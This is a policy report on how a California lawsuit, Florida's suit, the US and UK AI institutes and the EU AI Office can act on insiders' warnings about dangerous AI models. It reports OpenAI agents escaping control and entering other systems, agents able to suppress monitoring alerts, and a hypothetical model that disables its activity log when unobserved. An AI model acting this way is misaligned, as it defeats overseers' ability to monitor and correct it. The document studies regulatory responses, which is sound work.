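In the complaint, Bonta's lawyers accuse OpenAI of stonewalling. They say it answered their subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts", and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders. They did get an admission that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that this is the company's own count of losses of control, not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

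On 16 November, about seven weeks after the subpoena, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* called the suit the first by a state over the cyberattacks.

The first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. He also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and let agents enter other people's systems without permission. The second claim is public nuisance. The state argues that unsafe testing threatens businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this potential harm outweighs any social value of the testing.

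The caption of the complaint does not cite SB 53, and the state seeks the Unfair Competition Law's penalty of $2,500 per violation, not SB 53's maximum of $1 million. SB 53 could still be relevant to the first claim, since a breach of the act would be an unlawful practice. For instance, if the internal policies that OpenAI allegedly broke were part of its published safety framework, breaking them would violate the act.

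The attorney general could have several reasons for not seeking SB 53's own penalties. Accounts of the Hugging Face attack mention no injuries, so it may not count as a critical safety incident. A model deceiving its developer can count without an injury, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts, which might come closer to qualifying. To penalise misleading statements about risk under SB 53, the office would have to link them to catastrophic risk as the act defines it, while the Unfair Competition Law has no such threshold.

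#### What the state wants, and OpenAI's reply

The state wants civil penalties, the return of money or property that OpenAI gained through unfair competition, and any profits from the alleged misconduct. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000 in penalties, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people who received a misleading statement, which could make the total far larger.

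The court order would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties. Engadget reports that the order would require OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. A judge would have to decide how secure those environments must be, and checking that OpenAI complied would require technical staff.

In a statement reported in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since July and said it would continue to share information with the attorney general's office. The reports and cooperation could influence what a judge orders, but they do not answer the allegation that the company misled people before July. No court had ruled on either claim when International Business Times UK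 reported the filing.

Nobody has said publicly that an insider's report contributed to the case. The complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of an irreversible loss of control, but does not present their statements as confidential reports to the office. Its main allegations could have come from OpenAI's own statements, OpenAI's answers to the office, Hugging Face and the press. This is weak evidence that no insider helped, because an office with a confidential source would have good reason not to disclose it. On the day it sued, Bonta's office again asked people with relevant information to come forward.

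The case therefore shows more about how the office responds to a public disaster than about how it would treat a private warning. Bonta already knew about the attack and who had carried it out. An employee who predicted it in June would have been asking the office to investigate something that no victim had noticed.

### Florida's suit

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, over harm that ChatGPT allegedly does to its users. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten counts: four for deceptive and unfair trade practices, two for negligence, two for product liability, and one each for fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state also sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) puts the penalties the state seeks at up to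 $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure.

Florida and California both combine consumer law with nuisance law, but they seek different kinds of court order. Florida wants to stop OpenAI from collecting data on children under 13 without a parent's consent. A judge can easily understand that order, and an ordinary investigator could check whether the company obeys it. California is asking a judge to supervise how a company tests experimental models, including ones the public has never used. That order would more directly address the dangers that worry safety researchers, but it would be much harder to write and enforce.

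Florida's case also depends partly on what people inside the company knew. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges in *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI* that OpenAI and Altman disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. An employee who kept a copy of such a warning, with the date and the manager's reply, could help prove that the company knew about the danger when it told users the product was safe.

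An employee can take a report to any of several interested states. A coalition of attorneys general was requesting information from OpenAI in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). Eight states sued in October over harm to ChatGPT users, and Reuters reports that several attorneys general are investigating the breaches tied to OpenAI's models. Each office has its own laws and priorities, so one might pursue a report that another would put aside.

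### Dangers that no statute forbids

The Institute for Law & AI argues that the attorney general has no clear mandate without a legal violation. That is true under SB 53, which gives the office nothing to enforce against a company whose dangerous conduct is lawful. But Bonta's suit suggests that deception and nuisance law already cover some conduct that no AI statute forbids.

Bullock and Arnold give the example of a company that misdescribes its test results and releases a model able to carry out cyberattacks. The likely damage is too small for SB 53 to cover, but the Unfair Competition Law applies regardless of the amount. An employee who could show that the company knew its public account was false would give the attorney general's office a fairly ordinary deception case.

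If the company had said nothing about the tests, there might be no deception, and the office would have to rely on nuisance. It would need to persuade a judge that a danger seen only in an internal evaluation was already serious enough to justify an order. Bonta can point to attacks that have taken place, but the office would have a much harder case if a researcher had found that a model gives good advice on making a pathogen and nobody had yet used it.

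Deception law could also encourage companies to promise less. SB 53 limits this by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. Employees can then compare those documents with what happens inside the company. The act may help attorneys general more by forcing companies to make claims about safety than through its penalties.

These broad laws do not specify in advance how to test a model safely, and a judge may have to work that out after something has gone wrong. Detailed rules would be fairer to companies and easier to enforce. Until such rules exist, these older laws are the main way an attorney general can get a court to change how a developer works.

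The office can also use a warning without suing anyone. In a September letter, Bonta and a bipartisan coalition of attorneys general urged Congress to regulate the developers of large AI models, citing recent incidents and insiders' warnings that the pace of development was becoming more dangerous. Attorneys general can write such a letter even when nobody has broken the law, though it cannot stop a release.

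### Federal preemption

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law. As of early December 2026, Congress had not taken any of these powers from the states, but the president and some members of Congress wanted to restrict state regulation of AI. By his office's count, Bonta has opposed three federal attempts to do so.

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but this one directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. Bonta still sued OpenAI eleven months later.

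The federal government or a developer could ask a court to strike down a state law because it conflicts with federal law or burdens interstate commerce too heavily. A ruling against SB 53 could end its penalties and reporting duties, but it would not by itself stop California from using the Unfair Competition Law or nuisance law, which apply to every industry. News reports of Bonta's suit do not mention a federal challenge to the suit.

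An act of Congress could weaken these powers the most. If it overrode only state laws written for frontier AI, it could eliminate SB 53's penalties and the annual summary. Bonta's two claims against OpenAI would probably survive, though he could no longer use SB 53 to show that a practice was unlawful. If Congress instead barred states from using any law to control how companies develop or test models, it could block both claims. Trahan's reworked FRONTIER Act would weaken state powers less because it would leave stricter state laws in place.

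## What can the US and UK institutes do with a report?

CAISI and UK AISI can test models, often with the developer's help, and tell more powerful people in government what they find. Unlike an attorney general, they cannot demand documents from an AI company or take it to court. They also cannot fine a developer or make it pause training or delay a release.

### Legal basis

No legislature created either institute. The Commerce Department set up CAISI inside NIST. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page the agency has since updated, describes its work in this field as research, testing, guidelines and standards, and the application of best practices, none of which lets NIST's staff give a company orders.

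British ministers set up UK AISI through a policy paper, and the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) classes it with advisory bodies. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights says that the institute has no statutory power and that developers deal with it voluntarily, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The committee also says that UK regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to block a release that poses unacceptable risks.

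A bad test result has no automatic consequences either. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology says UK AISI's evaluations are not pass/fail tests and set no conditions for deployment. A company could still launch a model even if UK AISI had confirmed an employee's warning about it the day before.

### The American testing framework

In 2026 the US government considered mandatory testing and decided against it. An early draft of an executive order would have required vetting before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order President Trump signed on 2 June (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) makes participation voluntary. A developer can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing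 it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The order does not name CAISI, but CNA reports that CAISI plays a role in the framework. The order assigns the framework's design to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, which must consult NIST. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities, so a report about biological weapons would fit the framework poorly.

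The administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. An employee deciding at that time whether to approach CAISI could not check what the government would be allowed to do with a participating company's model.

CAISI also has its own agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later agreed to submit new models for review before release (The Decoder, *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*). On the day of the June order, OpenAI called for mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models and for whistleblower protections. Making the tests mandatory would probably require an act of Congress.

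Changes in the autumn affected who directs CAISI more than what it can do. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a news report that CNA cites. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The accord that OpenAI and other companies signed with the White House in September also relies on voluntary standards, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

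### British proposals for new powers

Labour earlier planned a bill that would have made companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turned UK AISI into an arm's-length body, which works at some distance from ministers, according to media reports cited in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. The change would have made UK AISI more independent, but an arm's-length body still needs a statute to give it powers over companies. The bill had not appeared by September 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

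The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary". He also announced plans to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, to cover identifying and reporting serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, replied that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She also pointed out that any duty to report might apply only to the operators of essential services that AI systems attack, not to the companies that build the systems.

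The most detailed proposal, from the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, would deliberately leave UK AISI without powers. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises the plan. UK AISI would supply technical evidence, ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could pause dangerous training, block a release or suspend a service. The committee also wants protected channels for whistleblowers.

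Keeping the tester and the regulator separate could help UK AISI keep its access, since companies may be more open with testers who cannot punish them. But someone would then have to make sure that an employee's report to the institute reached the regulator in time.

A private member's bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel goes further. It would ban artificial superintelligence and have the government monitor and restrict its "precursors", according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Such bills rarely become law, and this one lacks government support.

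### Testing the claim

Suppose an employee reports that a new coding model switches off its activity log when it sees no sign of being monitored. Staff at an institute could build a task that gives the model a chance to do this. They would run the task many times, with and without signs that a person is monitoring the model, and compare how often it switches off the log. They don't need anyone's permission to design this test. The employee's details would make the test much better, because staff would know which version of the model to ask for and what triggers the behaviour.

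Whether institute staff need the developer's consent to run the test depends on the model. If the developer has published the weights, the staff can download and test the model themselves. The ministerial statement *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025) commits UK AISI to testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". If the model is closed but on sale, the staff can buy access like other customers, although the company's terms may forbid attacks on its safeguards and the company can suspend the account.

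An insider's warning would often be most useful before a model is released, but at that stage institute staff need the developer's consent to access the model. The AI Security Institute says it has access to leading models before deployment and "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. But an agreement giving it access to one model does not entitle it to see another. A company can decline to provide a model it uses only internally, or provide a version that differs from the one the employee saw.

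An agreement can also limit what the testers do. The June order makes access subject to requirements on use, confidentiality and nondisclosure. If a company has agreed only to tests of hacking ability, CAISI might need further permission to test whether the model switches off its log.

UK AISI has sometimes needed the US government's consent, as well as the developer's, to test a model. The Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing some frontier models. UK AISI had resumed testing by 12 October, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A British official who received a report during the block might have had no lawful way to check it on the model.

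### Asking the developer

The institutes can ask a company about a report, but the company does not have to answer. UK AISI already tells companies about the flaws it finds. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, told the New York Times that the companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". The Indian Express republished the interview as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

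Asking a company about an insider's report is riskier than raising an ordinary finding, because the question can expose the insider. If UK AISI asked about an internal test that only six people had seen, the company would know that one of them had talked. A subpoena can expose an employee in the same way, but the company has to respond to it.

If the institute already has access to the model, it can better protect the employee by adding the alleged behaviour to a planned round of tests and presenting the result as its own finding. This works only for problems that outside testers could plausibly have discovered themselves, such as a weak safeguard. Testing the model would not reveal a manager's decision to hide a test result.

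### Briefing ministers, security agencies and enforcers

The institutes do not need a developer's consent to share an employee's disclosure with the rest of government. But the confidentiality terms of an access agreement may restrict who else can see what they learn through it. UK AISI's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. Officials should therefore keep evidence from the employee separate from evidence provided by the company, so that they can share the employee's evidence without breaching confidentiality terms.

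UK AISI has several routes into government. Its chief technology officer has also served as the Prime Minister's AI adviser. The 2025 ministerial statement set up a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office, and named the National Cyber Security Centre and the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as partners. If a report described a model that helps people make nerve agents, these bodies could start preparing for misuse even if the company did nothing.

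CAISI's main route for raising a warning is through the Commerce Secretary, and the planned transfers would bring some of its leaders closer to the White House. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, also has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. A warning that reached the task force in time could influence its report. But the President has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", so officials could believe an employee and still fail to persuade him.

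The June order provides a more practical option for reports of software vulnerabilities. It directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry to confirm vulnerabilities and coordinate patches. If an employee revealed that a model had found serious flaws in widely used software, CAISI could pass the details to the clearinghouse, and the software's makers could fix the flaws without anyone having to restrain the AI company.

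An institute can also send a report to an enforcer, again without the company's consent, although it should ask the employee first. The June order directs the US Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. A developer whose agents escaped by accident would be harder to prosecute, because the main federal hacking law generally requires intent. CAISI could also write to a state attorney general, who has broader civil powers, but an administration that wants to restrict state AI laws might discourage that.

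In Britain there may be nobody suitable to send the report to. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told Reuters it was monitoring the recent hacking incidents closely, according to ITPro's *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*. The office could act if a developer mishandled personal data. If the report describes an unreleased model that is dangerous but lawful, UK AISI can tell a minister, but no regulator has the power to stop the release.

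### No published channel for insiders

In describing its work, neither institute mentions a channel for employees' reports or explains what its staff do with unsolicited ones. An employee can still write to a general contact address, but would have no published assurance that anyone would reply, keep their name secret or refrain from asking the company about the report.

Many of UK AISI's staff used to work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so an employee of one of those companies may well know someone at the institute. A private message to a former colleague could reach an expert within minutes. But the employee might then have no proof of having told the institute, and the former colleague could be in an awkward position if the message contained trade secrets.

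In September 2026 even OpenAI seems to have lacked a suitable channel to the federal government. Mint reports that the company wanted to tell the government about its models' misbehaviour and said it would propose a mechanism for doing so. A mechanism for companies might not be open to their employees.

In his October speech, Narayan told AI companies to "listen when your scientists warn of severe dangers". He could make a similar promise on the government's behalf without new legislation. UK AISI could publish a secure address, name the staff who read the messages, and state when it would contact the developer. CAISI could do the same. Employees would still lack legal protection, but they would know how their report would be handled before they risked their jobs by sending it.

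### Can advice work faster than a lawsuit?

An adviser can raise the alarm while still unsure, whereas a lawyer needs evidence that will stand up in court. On 29 November 2026, UK AISI's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the growing risks of AI (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outpace the ability to oversee and control them. Burnham quoted this conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*), but a judge would be unlikely to order a company to do anything on the basis of it.

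At the same hearing, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He had called the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November to ask how worried they were about the pace of progress. By comparison, California's attorney general took about seven weeks to go from a subpoena to a lawsuit against OpenAI, and a court order could take far longer.

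The comparison somewhat overstates the adviser's influence. Burnham had been talking to the institute for days before the letter, and a cyberattack had just forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline. The letter gave a general warning and did not accuse a particular company based on an insider's report. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and to work with UK AISI, but the announcement did not require them to do anything. The institute changed the government's priorities within days, which is different from changing how a company behaves.

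An institute can sometimes get a company to fix a problem. Davies's team got past the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours, less time than an attorney general would take to draft a first letter. He says companies strengthen their systems after hearing from his team.

But a company can ignore advice, or withhold the information the adviser needs. In 2024, Computer Weekly reported that a Commons committee was "concerned" by suggestions that UK AISI had been unable to test unreleased models, even though companies had agreed to allow it. Companies have since given the institute more access. But fixing a weak safeguard usually takes a company few resources and improves its product, whereas postponing a major release could lose it customers and its lead over competitors. A company's willingness to fix safeguards is therefore weak evidence that it would postpone a release because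 an institute asked.

The government can also put pressure on developers. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* argues that the June order seems meant to achieve something close to mandatory approval through voluntary participation. Under the order, participating developers choose their early customers together with the government, so officials would have some influence over a company that rejected CAISI's advice. The Defense Department had already put pressure on Anthropic by labelling it a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology.

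Pressure of this kind can work quickly, but how it is used depends on what the officials want. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration. An employee who reports a danger to CAISI cannot know whether officials will use the information to make the model safer, use it in an unrelated dispute with the company, or ignore it because the administration favours the company.

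## How does the EU AI Office combine expertise with enforcement?

The EU AI Office has powers that the American and British institutes lack. It can require a developer to hand over documents and give its testers access to a model. The office is part of the European Commission, which can fine a developer that refuses. It also runs a publicly advertised channel for reports from people inside AI companies. Since the enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, employees have been able to send evidence of a dangerous model to one body that has both testers and the means to penalise the company.

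### The whistleblower tool

The AI Office launched its AI Act Whistleblower Tool on 24 November 2025, according to *EU AI Office Launches Whistleblower Tool To Report AI Act Breaches* (Ancenys, 2025). The tool is for people with a professional connection to a "provider", the act's word for a company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market. *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (Creatives Unite, 2025) quotes the Commission's description, which includes current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders and board members. Contractors and suppliers can use it too, according to *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (AI Whistleblower Initiative, 2025). The initiative supports insiders at AI companies and advised the office on the tool's policies.

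The tool accepts reports of suspected breaches of the AI Act. *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a guide from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists breaches of the rules on prohibited practices, transparency, high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission has also invited reports of "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". A warning about a danger that breaks no law would fit that description, but the person who sends it has narrower legal protection than someone who reports a breach.

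A person can write a report in any official EU language, attach documents, and leave out their name. The office's staff can then ask questions through an encrypted inbox, and the person can answer anonymously, so testers can get the details they need to reproduce a failure. AIWI says that three dedicated staff members receive all the reports and need the person's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties.

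The office has also set itself deadlines, which Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, summarises:

- within seven working days, it confirms that it has received the report;
- within fourteen working days, it says whether it is competent to handle the case;
- within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances, it gives feedback on what it has done.

An employee who calls the California attorney general's hotline has no right to any of this. But feedback after three months may only confirm that an investigation is under way, and a company can release a model long before then.

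The reporting tool cannot stop a company from guessing who sent a report once the office starts asking about it. AIWI called the tool's safeguards promising but said it could not verify them in practice. The European Commission's page on the tool does not list the number of reports received, and the Commission does not seem to have publicly linked any investigation to a report.

### Complaints tools

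Any person or organisation can use a separate AI Act Complaint Tool, but they must give their name and contact details. The tool covers only AI systems, such as chatbots, that the AI Office supervises directly. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that these are mainly systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines.

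The European Commission does not accept complaints under Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act through its complaint form. Those articles set out the main duties of companies that provide general-purpose models. Someone could use the form to complain that a chatbot manipulates its users in a way the act prohibits, but not that its developer failed to test whether the model could help with biological weapons.

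Complaints about those articles have their own channel. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) limits it to businesses that build products on another company's model, and these businesses must identify themselves. According to PPC Land, the accused company can see the file to defend itself, and the Commission keeps the personal data for ten years after closing the case.

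An independent academic who finds a dangerous flaw in a model does not qualify for any of these channels, because they have no professional connection to the developer and no product built on the model. They can still write to the office, but they cannot use the tool's inbox, and its deadlines do not apply.

### Protection against retaliation

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to forbid retaliation against people who report breaches of certain EU laws. Article 87 of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons* reproduces, extended the directive to breaches of the act from 2 August 2026. For the first eight months of the AI Office's whistleblower tool, the Commission warned users that the law would not protect them if their employer retaliated against them for breaking a non-disclosure agreement.

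In their guide for AI workers, Koivula and Koch explain that the directive covers employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and people who have left the company. A worker can go straight to the authorities without telling the employer first. If the employer then dismisses or demotes the worker, the employer has to show that the report was not the reason. The worker is protected even if the report turns out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and showed a breach.

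The directive would help the billing engineer who found a test report showing that a model gives expert help with a nerve agent. In California, the engineer had no protection because handling such risks was not part of the job. An engineer in the same company's Dublin office would be protected when reporting the risk if they reasonably believed that the company had failed to deal with it as the AI Act requires.

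If the authorities take no appropriate action within three months, or six in exceptional cases, the directive protects a worker who goes public. It also protects a worker who goes public immediately if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public interest. Koivula and Koch warn that member states have implemented this part of the directive differently, often making publication a last resort.

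National law also affects the rest of the protection. A directive sets out what national laws must achieve, so a dismissed worker normally brings a claim under national law in a national court. In 2024 the Commission found that several member states had not properly implemented the rules on what people can report and how the law protects them. Koivula and Koch expected some states to be late in adding the AI Act. When they wrote, Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, had not designated anyone to receive AI reports.

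They also thought that reporting to a national authority would probably protect workers better than reporting directly to Brussels, but they wrote before the tool existed. Article 6 of the directive gives people who report to an EU body the same protection as people who report to a national authority, so on paper, using the tool should not reduce a worker's protection.

The larger gap is in protection for people who work outside the EU. The directive applies to professional relationships under EU law, but OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London. Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI* points out that workers in the United States can use the tool, but the office cannot protect them from retaliation.

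California law does little to help San Francisco employees who report to the AI Office. Section 1107.1 does not list the Office as a recipient, and section 1102.5 covers breaches of American federal, state and local rules, so it would not cover a report that a company broke only the EU's AI Act. AIWI suggests that the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme could protect some American insiders if the company had materially misled its shareholders, but they would have to follow a separate procedure and should see a lawyer first. For most San Francisco employees, anonymity is the main protection the AI Office's reporting tool offers.

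### From a question to a fine

Once the office believes a report about a model may be right, it can ask the company for documents and other information, and it can fine the company for a false answer. Like a subpoena, a request works better when the office knows what to ask for. An insider can tell it, for example, which evaluation the company left out of its documentation.

If the documents do not settle the matter, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92 of the act. It can demand access to the model through the company's API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

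Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the company to comply with the act, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before the Commission requires any of these measures, the office can open a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers commitments during that dialogue, the Commission can make them legally binding.

The Commission can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine are an intentional or negligent breach of the model rules, ignoring the Commission's requests or answering them misleadingly, refusing access to a model, and failing to carry out a corrective measure. The 3 per cent limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. For a company with turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared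 with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

The Commission decides on fines itself, whereas California's attorney general has to persuade a judge before a company pays a penalty. Before deciding, the Commission sends the company its preliminary findings and hears its reply. The company can challenge the decision before the EU's Court of Justice.

The office's powers to enter premises and interview people are narrower. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes them as applying to the AI systems that the office supervises, such as a chatbot built by the same company as its underlying model. If an insider reports that managers are hiding a bad test result for a model, the office can demand the result, but it may have to connect the case to one of those systems before it can search the company's premises.

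### Does the company have to break a rule?

A report that attorneys general would struggle to use can describe a breach of EU law. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the large-scale harms providers must address, including chemical and biological incidents, loss of control, and cyber offence. The act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold.

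In Bullock and Arnold's example of a model that can carry out cyberattacks, the weak safeguards could themselves breach Article 55, because the company has to reduce the risk as well as describe it honestly. The office would still have to show that the risk was systemic and the safeguards inadequate, and the company's experts would contest that technical argument.

Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate one of these advanced models to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, even if it does not suspect that the provider broke a rule. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk, and can fine it for failing to do so. Neither California's attorney general nor UK AISI has an equivalent power.

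The directive, however, protects employees only if they report a breach. Someone who reports a risk they acknowledge is lawful might prompt an evaluation and still have no claim if the company fires them. A careful employee would therefore explain which duty they think the company has neglected, even if the report is mainly about the danger.

The duties in Articles 53 to 55 fall on companies that place models on the EU market, so models that a company uses only internally are a harder case. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the directive would cover a warning about risks from internal use alone. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but a company could argue that the act does not yet apply to a model it has not put on the market.

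OpenAI, for example, had not released one of the models behind the Hugging Face attack. An employee who had warned the office about the tests in June could have cited the duties attached to GPT-5.6, if it was already on sale in the EU. The employee would have had a weaker legal case about the unreleased model, which may have been more dangerous.

### The scientific panel's alerts

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and national authorities, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The Commission has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as Lead Scientific Adviser.

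Under Article 90 of the act, the panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The panel must give its reasons and describe the relevant facts. The Commission may then request information or evaluate the model, but it is not obliged to.

Employees have no way under the act to request an alert, but the act does not bar the panel from using insiders' information. The office could pass the technical content of a report to the panel without identifying its author. The office could also investigate without the panel's permission, although an alert from independent experts would make it harder for the company to dismiss the report as a disgruntled employee's opinion.

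An employee could also contact a panel member directly, but the directive protects reports to competent authorities, and a single expert may not count as one. The whistleblower tool is safer, and the employee can use it to ask that the panel see the evidence. Accounts of the office's first months of enforcement do not mention any qualified alert.

### The first four months of enforcement

The office sent its first requests for information in late August, within weeks of gaining its new powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq gives August 29. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the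 recipients.

By late November the Commission had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Rapporteur report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission asked how many safety incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, the same concern that Korbak says led OpenAI to dismiss him.

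No fine on a provider of a general-purpose model was publicly known by early December 2026. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups and supporters including the computer scientist Stuart Russell were still urging EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. Four months is too short to conclude that the Commission will avoid penalties. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Commission official said before August that the office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with companies. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that had called for early use of the powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". The Trump administration's hostility to EU fines on American companies may also make the Commission cautious.

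Staffing could limit the office more than its legal powers do. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people, slightly fewer than Agence Europe counted in the AI safety unit. UK AISI has a much larger technical staff and no enforcement duties. The EU unit can call on outside experts, but a few dozen people still have to check the claims of every major developer selling in Europe. The open letter objected that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and called on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. An insider who can show that a declaration is false would save the unit much of the work of checking it.

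Combining testing with enforcement may make companies more guarded, because the testers can also punish them. Mondaq advises companies to review their answers to the AI Office thoroughly and internally before sending them, since mistakes can lead to fines. The office can compel companies to answer, but the answers may come from lawyers, and its testers would learn more from engineers.

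## Who can judge whether a technical claim is true?

The power to demand a company's files or run its model is useful only to an office whose staff can interpret what they get. For example, an employee might report that a published safety test understated what a new model can do. The company says the model rarely gets past the early stages of a simulated cyberattack. The employee says the testers cut every run short, and that the model completed the attack in a longer run the company did not publish.

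The office that receives this report has to work out what the employee is claiming, check that the evidence is authentic, repeat the test or find another one, estimate how severe the danger is, and decide whether the company has broken a rule. The table shows what each step requires.

| Step | People | Access to the model | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the claim | Someone who has run model evaluations | None | None |
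| Authenticate the evidence | Specialists in digital evidence | None, though the company's own records help | An ordinary computer |
| Repeat or replace the test | Engineers who build evaluations, and experts in the danger | The right version, ideally without its safeguards | Often a great deal |
| Estimate the severity | Experts in the danger, such as people who defend networks | Useful for follow-up tests | Varies |
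| Apply the rules | Lawyers | None, but they need the company's documents | None |

### Understanding the claim

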